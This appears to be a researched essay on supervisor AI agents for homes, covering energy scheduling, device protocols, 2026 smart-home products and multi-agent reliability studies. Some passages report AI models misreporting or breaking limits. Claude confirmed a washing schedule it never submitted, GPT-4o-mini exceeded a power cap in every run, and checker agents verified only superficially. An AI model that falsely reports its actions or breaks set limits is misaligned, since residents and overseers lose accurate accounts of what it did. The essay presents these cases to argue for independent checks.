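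In an earlier version, the critic reported only the first fault it found, and none of 54 attempts at scheduling the whole home passed. With fuller feedback, all six runs of two larger models passed. But that feedback covered every heating setting from 8:00 to 17:45, so the critic probably did much of the arithmetic for the models. A conventional optimiser solved the same problem in about 0.05 seconds, while the better of the two models took 34 seconds and produced a schedule that cost 19% more. The argument for using a language model here therefore has to rest on its ability to interpret requests.

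In *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) tested a single agent, without an independent check, in situations where the cheapest schedule would break a limit. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small OpenAI model, exceeded a 9-kilowatt household cap in every run. Its schedules looked cheaper than the best valid one only because they broke the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both gave the correct 6:30 deadline in their explanations but scheduled the start half an hour too late to meet it. Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but someone reading only the explanation wouldn't notice the ones that remain. Jonah and colleagues conclude that a separate program has to check the schedule itself before any device acts on it, and Zhao and colleagues designed their critic on the same principle.

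If the plan passes, the supervisor either carries it out or escalates it to a person. It should also write a log from the commands and device readings, because a model's account of its actions can be false. In one of Jonah and colleagues' set-ups, software had to extract commands from the model's free text. In most of Claude's failures with single appliances there, it fluently confirmed a schedule it had never submitted, so a resident would have read that the washing was booked when it wasn't.

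Anthropic had similar trouble diagnosing failures. Users complained that agents missed obvious information, and its engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad search, a poor source or a broken tool until they recorded every step. Two runs can differ even when they start from the same instructions, so repeating a failed job may not reproduce the failure. This makes the original log important for a household, which can't repeat the evening.

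A log would be more useful still if it helped people undo actions, which requires linking each action to the information and permission behind it. When Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent agents, they found more research on how agents store and retrieve information than on how to govern it or recover from errors. Even a perfect log would help people reverse only some actions, such as placing a grocery order, and not others, such as having left a room cold.

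### What the extra agents buy

Anthropic reports that, on its internal test of research questions, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One question asked for every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The group divided the companies among its agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

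The company's own figures suggest that much of the gain came from doing more work. The group used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token count alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Zhu and Cai note that comparisons using equal amounts of computing cast doubt on whether some gains reported across the field come from how the agents are organised at all.

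Dividing the work can still be the most practical way to use those tokens in a long search through hundreds of companies. But a household would probably gain little from having several agents think at length about whether to delay a car by three hours.

### Central, layered and peer-to-peer arrangements

Anthropic's system is centralised, with every subagent reporting to one lead agent. In the flat, a central supervisor would give a person one place to ask why the car hadn't charged. They might get only a summary, though, because details get lost when workers report upwards. Anthropic compares this to the "game of telephone" and recommends that some subagents save their full results in files and send the lead agent only a reference. An inspector could then read the original work as well as the summary. Jonah and colleagues went further and replaced the specialists with a single agent that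 has six tools. It coordinated three appliances well in ordinary conditions, and its record is one sequence of steps. They warn that more devices, batteries or longer plans may still justify specialists.

In a layered arrangement, each manager deals mainly with the ones directly above and below it. This suits decisions made on different timescales. A heat pump's controller can adjust the compressor every few seconds while the supervisor revises the evening's plan every 15 minutes. A person can inspect the objective at each level, which is easier than reading every command. Following one decision from top to bottom is much harder, particularly when different companies keep the records. Most homes with a nominally central supervisor would probably have layers anyway, because the supervisor's commands would pass through a manufacturer's online service and then the device's own controller.

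Peer-to-peer agents have no common superior, so they have to reach agreements with one another. Kephart and Chess describe several ways to do this. An agent can serve requests in order of arrival until it runs out of capacity, name a price in real or artificial money, or bargain over several rounds. It can also refuse a request that conflicts with its goals. The charger and the heat pump could use artificial money to bid for the flat's 8 kilowatts without needing to know anything about the grandmother's medical history or the adults' calendar, which is good for privacy. But each agent would have a record of only its own side of each agreement, so a person who wanted to explain a cold bedroom would have to combine several records.

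Peers can also destabilise one another. If the charger and the heat pump both detect spare capacity, both may start, overload the connection, stop, and then repeat the cycle. Kephart and Chess warn about this kind of oscillation, which arises because the agents are all adapting to one another. Each device's log might look reasonable on its own, so a person would see the fault only by comparing the logs. How easily a person can inspect each of the three arrangements doesn't show how often it makes mistakes.

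### Three protocols

A supervisor can only command devices and services that accept its messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI applications to outside tools and data. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes the problem MCP was meant to solve, which is that a model without tools can only suggest steps that its user has to carry out one by one. With MCP, a calendar or a price service can offer its functions in a standard form, and the model can call them itself.

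The Model Context Protocol project (2026) says its main software kits get nearly half a billion downloads a month, although one developer's automated systems may account for many of them. Its July 2026 specification makes the protocol's core *stateless*, which means each request must now carry whatever the receiving service needs to answer it, instead of relying on a continuous session. A household supervisor's record of pending tasks, such as charging a car when power is cheaper, must therefore be stored outside the protocol's core.

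Agent-to-agent protocols, such as Agent2Agent, let one agent hand a task to another without seeing how the other works. The flat's supervisor could ask a supermarket's agent for a delivery at six and find out whether it had accepted the order, but not how the supermarket had set its prices. Companies often want this arrangement because it lets them cooperate without revealing their methods. It also limits what even a very good supervisor could tell the household.

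Matter is a device standard that Amazon, Apple, Google and other companies developed so that a lock or thermostat from one manufacturer would work with another company's smart-home platform. It defines device types, what each type can report and which commands it accepts. The platform is the *control layer*, through which agents monitor and operate devices. Matter also lets several platforms control the same device, which is convenient for a family with different phones, but two supervisors could then give one thermostat conflicting commands.

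The boundaries between these protocols may change. Zhu and Cai mention an August 2026 preview in which Anthropic proposed a Model Hardware Standard, a common layer that would let agents discover and operate many kinds of programmable devices.

Zhu and Cai argue that MCP and Agent2Agent let systems work together but don't establish that it is safe to delegate to them. For example, a supervisor could send the heat pump a valid message that lets a frail woman's bedroom go cold. Zhu and Cai also distinguish the person who delegates a task from the people it affects, who need their own ways to learn about it, object and get a remedy. Connecting the hall camera to the supervisor doesn't give the carer any of these.

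### A decision about heat

On another evening in the invented flat, the price of electricity rises from 0.20 to 0.60 euros a kilowatt-hour between five and eight. The charger draws 7 kilowatts and the heat pump 2. The supervisor saves 0.40 euros for every kilowatt-hour it delays until after eight. Delaying all the charging saves 7 × 3 × 0.40 = 8.40 euros. Running the heat pump at half power and making up the heat later saves 1 × 3 × 0.40 = 1.20 euros.

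Kephart and Chess expected people to give such systems their goals as a formula for scoring outcomes, together with limits that the system must not break. The supervisor could choose the plan with the highest score on this formula:

**score = (comfort weight × comfort) − (cost weight × extra cost)**

Comfort starts at zero and falls by one for every degree the flat cools below its usual 21 °C. Extra cost is what the household pays above the ordinary price. The cost weight is 1 and the comfort weight is 0.50, so a one-degree drop counts as much as 50 cents of extra cost. Whoever sets the comfort weight therefore has a good deal of power over what happens that evening. Two limits are fixed. The grandmother's room must stay at 20 °C or more, and the car must be charged to at least 40% by 7:00 the next morning.

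Suppose that half power would cool the whole flat by two degrees, to 19. The supervisor then has four plans to compare.

| Plan from five to eight | Extra cost (euros) | Cooling (degrees) | Score | Grandmother's room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge now, full heating | 10.80 | 0 | −10.80 | 21 °C |
| Charge now, half heating | 9.60 | 2 | −10.60 | 19 °C |
| Delay charging, full heating | 2.40 | 0 | −2.40 | 21 °C |
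| Delay charging, half heating | 1.20 | 2 | −2.20 | 19 °C |

The car's limit is easy to meet. If its 60-kilowatt-hour battery is at 10%, it needs another 18 kilowatt-hours, which takes a little under three of the eleven hours between eight and seven. If one of the adults needed the car at ten that night, two hours of charging would bring it only to about 33%, so the supervisor would also have to use some of the expensive hours.

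Delaying the car's charging and halving the heating scores best, but it breaks the limit on the grandmother's room, so the supervisor only delays the charging. Nobody gets cold, the household avoids paying 8.40 euros, and the car is ready in the morning.

Without the limit on the grandmother's room, and with all else unchanged, the plan with half heating wins by 0.20 points, and her room falls to 19 degrees to save 1.20 euros. The formula also measures comfort for the flat as a whole, so a colder bedroom for a woman who sits still all evening counts no more than a colder hall.

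A household that doesn't want constant notifications might reasonably tell the supervisor to contact the adults only when it can't find a plan that meets every limit. It finds one in both versions of the evening, so it doesn't contact them. If the heat pump had broken down while the limit was still in place, the supervisor would have warned them about the bedroom. Removing the limit removes that warning as well as the protection, and the supervisor can still truthfully log that the evening's plan met all the limits.

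The limit on Grandma's room could be lost by accident if the family replaced the supervisor and failed to copy that setting across. Ding and colleagues warn that agents which condense their memories can lose details that a later action needs, so "keep Grandma's room at 20 or above" might turn into "the household likes warm rooms". An independent checker wouldn't necessarily help, because Zhao and colleagues' critic checks only declared limits. In their standard test, the temperature range applies from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. After that, the rules require the heat pump to be off and set no limit on the temperature. With the same hours in the flat, the grandmother's room would have no minimum temperature for two of the three expensive hours.

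Raising the comfort weight would not reliably replace the temperature limit. With a weight above 0.60, the supervisor would keep the heating at full power this evening even without the limit. But if the price rose to 1.00 euro instead of 0.60, halving the heating would save 2.40 euros, and the weight would have to be above 1.20 to protect her. A fixed limit works at any price, but it can also become a target. If the heat pump could run at any power between half and full, the best plan within the limit would let her room cool to exactly the 20-degree limit.

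A language model might do better than the formula. It could infer from the fall sensor and the carer's visits that someone frail lives in the flat, and propose full heating without a rule telling it to. That would be fairly close to the sense of acceptable behaviour that Kephart and Chess hoped for. But the adults couldn't know that the grandmother's warmth depended on this inference until the model failed to make it one evening. The first sign might be that she asks the carer, who can't see the settings, for a blanket.

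## How much of this exists in 2026?

In 2026, most software that acts unasked in people's homes follows simple rules, while most software built on language models responds only when a user prompts it. The forecast depends on the two merging. That has started to happen in homes, where several large companies want to supply the supervisor agent. Hospitals, buildings and roads have older background systems, some backed by better evidence, but the best-documented ones don't use a supervisor agent.

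In their review of work up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai treat a product launch as evidence that a system is available, but not as proof that it is reliable. They found good evidence that agents can operate more kinds of software and equipment than before, but weaker evidence that agents finish jobs, recover from mistakes or produce results that others can check. Sales figures are also poor evidence of what a product does in the background, such as what a smart speaker does while nobody is talking to it.

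### The competition for the home

In *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world*, a September 2026 article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Shivam described Google, Amazon, Samsung and Apple as competing to own the home's control layer. Shivam argued that this layer may matter more than the quality of any company's assistant. If agents become interchangeable, the company that controls their access to the boiler and the door lock will still have power over all of them.

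Google offers both an agent and a control layer. The agent, Gemini for Home, is replacing the older Google Assistant on speakers and smart displays, and its recent updates mostly concern spoken requests. ID.nl's *Gemini in Google Home wordt slimmer* reports that since 11 November, when someone with several bedrooms asks for the bedroom light, the assistant should ask which bedroom they mean. Before that, it might pick the wrong one or give up. Google gave no figures for the improvement. Two weeks later, according to Infobae's *Google mejora la velocidad y fluidez de Gemini para el Hogar* (2026), the company fixed a fault that made Gemini lose track when someone turned off the lights and then said "turn them on again". *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that everyone who has the assistant now gets quicker responses to common commands, but several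 other features are still in early access.

Google's platform does less without being asked. Some cameras can recognise a familiar face and alert subscribers, and Infobae reports that Google extended this to two more models in November. Thermostats follow schedules that people still have to plan, though the same update makes this easier by letting them copy one day's temperatures to other days of the week.

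The control layer is newer. On 16 September Google announced Home MCP, a server that lets AI agents, including other companies', see which devices a home has, read their current state and history, and operate them. *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home* (Li, 2026) lists Google's Antigravity, Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, among those that can use it. According to *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* (Bonk, 2026), Google promised early access "in the coming weeks" to subscribers on its Premium Advanced plan. Shivam adds that these subscribers must be in the United States. With access this limited, few homes probably use it yet.

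At first, outside agents could only read and operate devices. Since the November update they can also view, create and change automations, the stored rules that a home carries out by itself. TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* (2026) also reports this change. ID.nl gives the example of a rule that dims the lights every evening. A person asks an agent once to write the rule, and Google Home then follows it every night without another request or any help from the agent. This probably takes less computing power than any other way to turn a language model's work into a background system, since the model runs only once.

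With these tools, an American household could already reproduce part of the invented flat's setup. The November update extended Home MCP to car chargers, so one of the adults could ask Claude for a rule that delays charging until nine. But the rule wouldn't account for the night shift at ten unless somebody had thought of it when asking. An agent could catch the conflict by checking the calendar, but it would have to run every afternoon.

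Google doesn't let outside agents unlock doors or permanently delete automations, but they can change automations or switch them off. The limit on deletion would do little for the grandmother that evening, because her room would get just as cold whether an agent deleted or switched off the rule that keeps it at 20 degrees. It would only make it easier for the adults to restore the rule afterwards.

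### Alexa, and the trouble with counting its users

Amazon's Alexa+ comes closer to a supervisor agent than any other product here. Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, describes it as coordinating specialised "experts" and outside services, though some users find it inconsistent. According to Shivam, Google lets outside agents into the home, while Amazon wants Alexa+ to be the main agent through which its services and devices work together.

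Alexa+ usually acts when someone speaks. Mynavi News' *生成AI搭載「Alexa+」が日本上陸* (2026), on the Japanese launch in October 2026, gives the example of a person saying it is getting hot and Alexa+ adjusting the air conditioning. Alexa+ is much better at interpreting requests than the older Alexa, which needed a command for a particular device, but the person still has to notice the heat and mention it.

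Amazon does advertise some actions that Alexa+ takes without being asked. AWS says its Omnisense platform combines signals from many sensors so that Alexa+ can start a morning routine when it recognises a particular person, or warn that the garage door is unlocked. Fortune (2025) reports that Panos Panay, head of Amazon's devices business, regards ambient listening as the point of the product. He also said that Alexa could tell a household how many guests had stopped by, which in the flat would include the carer.

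In October 2026 Amazon announced a bedside clock that resembles Sal's alarm clock in Weiser's 1991 article. According to Business Today's *Amazon launches 5 new Alexa devices with AI upgrades* (2026), it costs $199.99 and senses when its owner is sleeping lightly, so that it can wake them at a good moment within a window of 10 to 60 minutes around the alarm. It is a small background system that does one job, and the owner still sets the alarm.

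The number of people who have Alexa+ is unclear. In December 2025 it became available to anyone in the United States with an Echo speaker, and it is now free for Amazon Prime members. A month later, Tom's Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI* (2026) quoted Daniel Rausch, the vice-president in charge of Alexa, as saying it was "well into tens of millions of customers". Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption* reports the same figure as the number of customers who could opt in, not the number who did.

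Observer's *Andy Jassy Needs Alexa to Close the Sale* (2026) reports a much larger figure of more than 350 million customers using Alexa in the 12 months to the summer of 2026. But Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026) attributes that figure, which had passed 400 million by the end of October, to Alexa for Shopping, the assistant on Amazon's website and app that Amazon called Rufus until May. Someone who used it once to compare products would count, even with no Alexa device at home.

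PYMNTS's *Amazon Unveils Line of Tablets Powered by Alexa+* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in April that customers with Alexa+ interact with the assistant twice as much as before and use smart-home functions 50% more. If Amazon counts both in the same way, smart-home use has fallen by a quarter as a share of all interactions. So far, the better model seems to have increased conversation more than control of the house. The comparison isn't an experiment, though, and the people who upgraded first were probably more enthusiastic than most users.

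### Who coordinates a home with four platforms?

Samsung spreads the work across its SmartThings smart-home platform, its Bixby assistant and its appliances. Shivam reports that the appliances can adjust using information about the food in the house or how people sleep, and that the platform can learn habits and automate tasks. Apple has focused more on the phone. Its Home app is gaining features that group related notifications, describe what a security camera recorded and search old clips. These features help people understand what has happened at home, but people still decide what to do about it. Observer reports that Apple is preparing a larger move into home hardware. Shivam gives no user numbers for any of the four platforms.

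A household with a Nest thermostat, an Echo speaker and a Samsung washing machine therefore has several systems that could act as supervisor. Even within Google's platform, Gemini can reach the thermostat directly, while an outside agent can reach it through Home MCP. Shivam describes both routes but no way to resolve a conflict between the two agents. This may rarely matter for now, because both agents mostly act only when instructed, but it would matter more if both began to act on the price of electricity.

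Home Assistant, a free and open-source platform, shows what enthusiasts can already do. New Atlas' *Domesticating AI* describes the home of its writer, who has used the platform for about 12 years. His blinds follow the height of the sun, moisture sensors start the irrigation, and the battery buys and sells power as the price changes. Sensors, timers and "if this, then that" rules handle all of this without anyone asking. A language model on his own computer separately interprets speech, and can work out what "it" means when somebody says "turn it off". He still calls the set-up "a tinkerer's space" and not a mainstream appliance.

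In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, Bhutani (2026) gave a stronger model more access. Claude could read the state of every room and operate lights and air conditioning, but he used it mainly for maintenance, such as looking for abandoned devices, inconsistent names and faulty rules. It did this when he asked. Maintenance may be one of the more useful jobs for a language model at home, since the rules in an old installation tend to break without anyone noticing, but the work is occasional.

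Home Assistant lets users choose which devices an agent can reach, while Google decides for all customers of its platform which sensitive actions to block. The adults in the flat could use Home Assistant to hide the hall camera from every agent, but they would have to remember to do so.

A poll attached to Bhutani's article suggests that even enthusiasts are cautious. Of 396 readers, 30% would give an AI system full access to their home, 35% would allow read-only access with guardrails, 19% would use one only for troubleshooting, and 16% would refuse. The respondents were self-selected and probably more interested in gadgets than most people, yet only the first group clearly wanted to grant the full access a supervisor agent needs. With read-only access, it could report that the grandmother's bedroom was cold but couldn't turn up the heating.

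### Agents that run all day

The other new products of 2026 are personal agents that keep running after their owner puts down the phone. Root.cz lists Google's Gemini Spark, xAI's Grok Bot for office tasks, and Meta's Muse, which is aimed more at personal tasks. They run on their own computers, have access to tools and apps, and can work 24 hours a day. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell agent tools but do not present them as personal assistants that run continuously. Root.cz gives no user numbers.

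An agent may work all night on a job its owner requested, such as comparing 40 flats. OpenClaw can also start work without a new request, because it has a "heartbeat" setting that wakes the agent at regular intervals, by default every half an hour, to check whether anything needs attention. An agent running this way fits the definition of an ambient agent and is the nearest thing on the market to the D-Me that Dimitrios wore in the European scenario of 2001. Its owner still has to set it up and decide how much of their life to connect to it.

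These agents also depend on other companies giving them access. Amazon has blocked ChatGPT and Meta's shopping agent from reading its shop's pages, according to Modern Retail. AdExchanger's *Unrealized AI Investments Drag Amazon's Income* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that "few customers are doing much shopping this way yet". He had a reason to play it down, because the investors wanted to know whether outside agents were hurting Amazon's advertising business. But he also said Amazon expected to work with such agents eventually, and nobody has published figures that contradict him. A grocery agent like the one in the invented flat is still unusual.

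### Hospitals

The AI tools that have spread fastest in clinics are called ambient scribes, though they work only partly in the background. They record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the medical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. The doctor usually starts the recording, and the tool then runs in the background, at least for the doctor. The patient may or may not know about the tool and have agreed to its use.

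Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested two of these tools in a randomised trial published in 2025. They assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of working, and followed them for two months. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than the control group did. The difference for DAX was under 2% and could easily have been due to chance. Doctors who had a tool used it in only about a third of their visits, so the averages may understate the tools' effect when doctors use them.

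In a second 2025 trial, at the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians received Abridge's scribe in groups that started at different times over 24 weeks, so researchers could compare those who had the tool with those still waiting for it. The clinicians reported less burnout once they had it, though some of that improvement may come from expecting to feel better, since they knew when they had it. The two trials suggest that scribes save doctors a modest amount of time and give them more noticeable relief, with large differences between products. Neither trial is evidence for a supervisor agent, because each scribe does one job and a doctor checks its work.

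Systems that monitor hospital wards act with much less prompting. Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare group, runs a program in its Northern California hospitals that recalculates every hour how likely each ward patient is to deteriorate in the next 12 hours. It sends alerts to specially trained nurses off site, who decide which ones need action and then contact a nurse at the hospital. Kaiser's researchers reported in 2020 that, across 19 hospitals, patients whose scores crossed the alert threshold were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days where the program was running than where it had not yet begun. The hospitals adopted it in stages, not in a randomized order, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

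These nurses do much of what a supervisor agent would do in the forecast, except assign work. They spare busy staff most of the alerts and decide what is worth interrupting someone for. Kaiser thought the job important enough to pay people to do it, which supports the forecast's claim that background systems need something between them and the people they interrupt. The good results came from the program and the nurses together, so they don't show how a language model would do in the nurses' place.

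Fall alarms illustrate the risk of using sensors without that kind of organisation. In an American trial published in 2012, covering more than 27,000 patients, researchers randomly chose half of 16 hospital units and helped them use bed alarms much more. Alarm use rose as planned, but the number of falls did not go down. Those alarms were simple pressure sensors. A modern camera can probably detect earlier that a patient is about to get up, but somebody still has to reach the bed in time. The fall sensor in the grandmother's room has the same limitation, since it can raise an alarm after she falls but can't prevent the fall.

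A single patient might have an AI scribe in the clinic, a risk score on the ward and an alarm under the mattress, often from three different suppliers. A nurse usually combines the information from all three.

### Buildings, junctions and office work

Cooling large buildings suits a background system well, because the aim is easy to measure and the equipment already has sensors. In 2018 Google gave an AI system direct control of the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and chooses those that should use the least energy within safety limits. Ordinary control software checks the choice before carrying it out, and operators can take over at any time. In 2022 researchers from Google and its AI company DeepMind reported that a similar system saved about 9% and 13% of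 the energy in live tests at two commercial facilities. They were testing their own system at only two sites, but they used real equipment, whereas most of the home-energy research uses simulations.

Traffic lights have used both central and peer-to-peer coordination for years. Sydney has had a layered system since the 1970s, in which regional computers set the general timing and the controller at each junction makes small adjustments for the cars that arrive. Surtrac, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, has no central planner. Each junction calculates its own timing from the traffic it detects and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic coming from it. In a 2012 pilot at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, the researchers measured travel times about 25% shorter and waiting times about 40% shorter than under the previous timing plans. The size of the gain partly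 depends on how good the old plans were. But the pilot shows that background systems can coordinate well without a central planner, at least when they all do the same job and one organisation runs them all, neither of which is true in the flat.

AI is common in offices, but most of it consists of assistants that respond only when someone prompts them. One documented exception is a software repair pipeline at Google. When automatic tests find certain kinds of memory errors in the company's code, the pipeline uses a Gemini model to generate possible fixes, tests them and sends the best one to an engineer for approval. Google reported in early 2024 that the pipeline fixed 15% of the errors it targeted. Models have become far better at programming since then, so the present figure is probably much higher.

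In this case the event is clear, and a test can show whether the repair worked. Data-centre cooling has the same advantages. An office agent that answers emails or rearranges meetings lacks both, because nothing automatically measures whether it annoyed a customer. This may be one reason measured results are easier to find for cooling plants than for ambient office agents.

### Is it most AI?

Background systems almost certainly make more decisions than chatbots do, and one old system, Gmail's spam filter, is enough to show it. Google says that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, while OpenAI said in July 2025 that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Chatbot use has probably grown a good deal since then, but Google's figure covers only one email service and leaves out every message that the filter examined and let through.

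Smart homes give a similar result on a smaller scale. At Alexa+'s launch in Japan, an Amazon manager said that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions for Japanese customers in the past year, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). Her examples were spoken commands, such as asking for the air conditioning, but the total doesn't separate these from automatic routines. She put the number of customers in the millions. If there were only two million, each would account for an average of about 3.6 actions a day, compared with 288 decisions a day by the heating controller in the invented flat.

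Nobody outside the large AI companies can make the same comparison for computation, because the companies do not publish how their computing is split between jobs started by people and jobs started by events. But a spam check needs so little computing that 15 billion of them may well use less than 2.5 billion prompts do. Agents that run all day could change this quickly. One scheduled to run every half hour uses a language model 48 times a day, even if its owner asks it nothing.

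Spending is no easier to divide, because companies report what they earn from AI subscriptions, but the cost of the software in a boiler or a traffic signal is included in the price of the equipment.

These measures test whether AI is common and unnoticed. There is much less evidence that a supervisor will coordinate it, because the background systems with the largest numbers don't use one. Testing that claim would require a count of the homes and workplaces where a supervisor agent assigns work to other systems between human requests. None of Amazon's figures for Alexa measures this, and the homes with early access to Google's Home MCP have had it for only a few months.

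## Does a supervisor make the whole more reliable?

A supervisor agent makes a group of systems more reliable if it catches mistakes the others miss, seldom spoils work that was already right, and leaves essential devices running when it breaks down. In the largest controlled comparison so far, which included no tests in a home, language-model agents under a supervisor did much better on one kind of work, much worse on another, and about the same on average.

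The case for a supervisor is that it gives a household one place to check work, apply limits and keep a log. In the invented flat, only something that receives the plans of both the charger and the heat pump can detect that together they would overload the connection. The adults can raise the minimum temperature in the grandmother's room by changing one setting. When something goes wrong, one log shows what every system was doing, whereas eight separate logs might record different times for the same event.

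Capable agents also seem to be weakest at checking their own work. *CLI-Universe* (2026) ran four strong models on command-line tasks and sorted the failed attempts by main cause. Poor checking was the largest category for every model, at 47% to 60% of failures. Typically, the agent made a plausible attempt and stopped without properly confirming that it had reached the goal. The exact shares are uncertain because another model, GPT-5.4, sorted the failures. Still, a supervisor that checked results well could, in principle, address the most common cause of failure in capable agents.

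The argument against a supervisor is that everything then depends on one system, which can fail, be misled or be taken over by someone who means harm. Suppose that each of the flat's eight systems fails on one evening in 100, independently of the others. The household has about eight failures in 100 evenings, nearly always one at a time. Suppose instead that the eight systems never fail by themselves but all depend on a supervisor that fails on one evening in 100. The household still has about eight failures, but they all happen on the same evening, so the heating, the lock and the fall alarm stop together.

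False information can similarly have wider effects through a supervisor. A false calendar entry can make a calendar program show the wrong appointment, but it can make a supervisor change the heating, the charging and the grocery order. An attacker who takes over the charger can run up a bill, while one who takes over the supervisor also gains control of the lock and the camera.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a group of agents can fail in ways that its members don't, partly because each agent acts on incomplete information. A supervisor has more information than any one worker, but most of it comes from the workers' reports.

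### What controlled comparisons found

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the most careful comparison. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements: a single agent, several agents working separately, several under a central supervisor, several debating as peers, and several under a supervisor while also talking to one another. They used six sets of tasks, which gave 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. Every arrangement got about the same total computing, so a group couldn't do better just by doing more work, as Anthropic's research agents partly did.

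| Tasks | Single agent succeeds | Group with supervisor succeeds | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

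Kim and colleagues report an overall success rate of 46.3% with a supervisor and 46.6% for a single agent. Those figures match the average of four of the six task sets, excluding software repair and command-line work. The plain average of all six is slightly worse for the supervisor, at 44.0% against 45.5% for a single agent.

The results differed between tasks because not every task had enough work to divide among several agents. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the supervisor then combined their findings. A single agent went through the same material in sequence and ran out of room to analyse it in depth. In Minecraft, a video game in which players make objects from recipes, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the materials and a third made the object. Only the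 third was needed, because a lookup took one step and every agent could already see the materials. The other two used computing that the group needed for the task itself.

Managing a household's evening is like the Minecraft tasks in that each decision depends on the last, and like the office tasks in that it involves many tools. Neither comparison supports using a supervisor.

The study's most robust finding is that once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding more agents tended to create more overhead than benefit. The best models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so single agents now pass that mark on many more tasks. If the pattern holds, supervisors lose value as models improve. But the study doesn't show how much a supervisor helps an agent that already succeeds 99% of the time, the sort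 of reliability people expect from heating. At that level, most of the benefit would come from catching rare mistakes, and tests with 20 to 100 tasks contain too few of those to measure it.

The fixed budget also puts groups at a disadvantage. It averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, which is very little for several agents to share, and a company selling a supervisor could allow far more. In two of the six task sets, the researchers used only 20 tasks for each combination, so any single result from those sets could easily be 20 percentage points off.

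Kim and colleagues report that errors grow 17.2 times among agents working separately and 4.4 times under a supervisor. The researchers estimated these factors from records of the agents' token use, as a measure of the extra work that failures between agents cause. The factors don't mean that separate agents make 17 times as many mistakes. Groups failed on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Separate agents, for example, failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.2. After the researchers accounted for other differences between the arrangements, the larger error factors no longer helped to predict which arrangements succeeded.

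Supervisors did catch some mistakes. Agents under a supervisor forgot something established earlier in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline. The rate was nearly as low, at 11.2%, for agents that debated as peers. Across the arrangements with some form of checking, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average. Fewer errors didn't raise overall success because coordination took so much effort. A group with a supervisor needed 27.7 rounds of reasoning on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

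The quality of the workers seems to matter more than that of the supervisor. In the web-research tasks, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company, and for all three companies, strong workers under a weak supervisor did better than weak workers under a strong one. A household might therefore do better to spend its money on a good charging agent than on a clever coordinator, though this was a small experiment on one kind of task.

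The best group size depends on the measure used. Kim and colleagues found that, with a fixed budget, agents in groups larger than three or four each had too little left for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which let total token use rise with group size, found that agents building software applications together used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight. Total token use kept rising as groups grew, and low token use per agent doesn't mean that the finished application works.

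### How groups of agents go wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues worked with expert annotators to review records from seven popular multi-agent systems and sort the failures into 14 types. They later extended the collection to 1,642 records. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks. These rates don't explain why the systems failed, and they come from models that are now old, so the types of failure are more useful.

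Roughly 44% of the failures came from the design of the system. Agents ignored their task, repeated steps or didn't stop when they should have. Another third came from poor coordination between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification or ignoring what another agent had reported. The remaining quarter came from inadequate checking. Systems with a dedicated checker tended to do better, but the checks were often superficial. In one case, agents wrote a chess program, and the checker confirmed that the code would compile but didn't check whether the game followed the rules of chess.

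A household supervisor could easily make the same mistake. It might confirm that the heat pump accepted a valid command but not check whether the bedroom got warmer. Checking that requires a thermometer in the bedroom, and someone has to decide beforehand what temperature counts as success.

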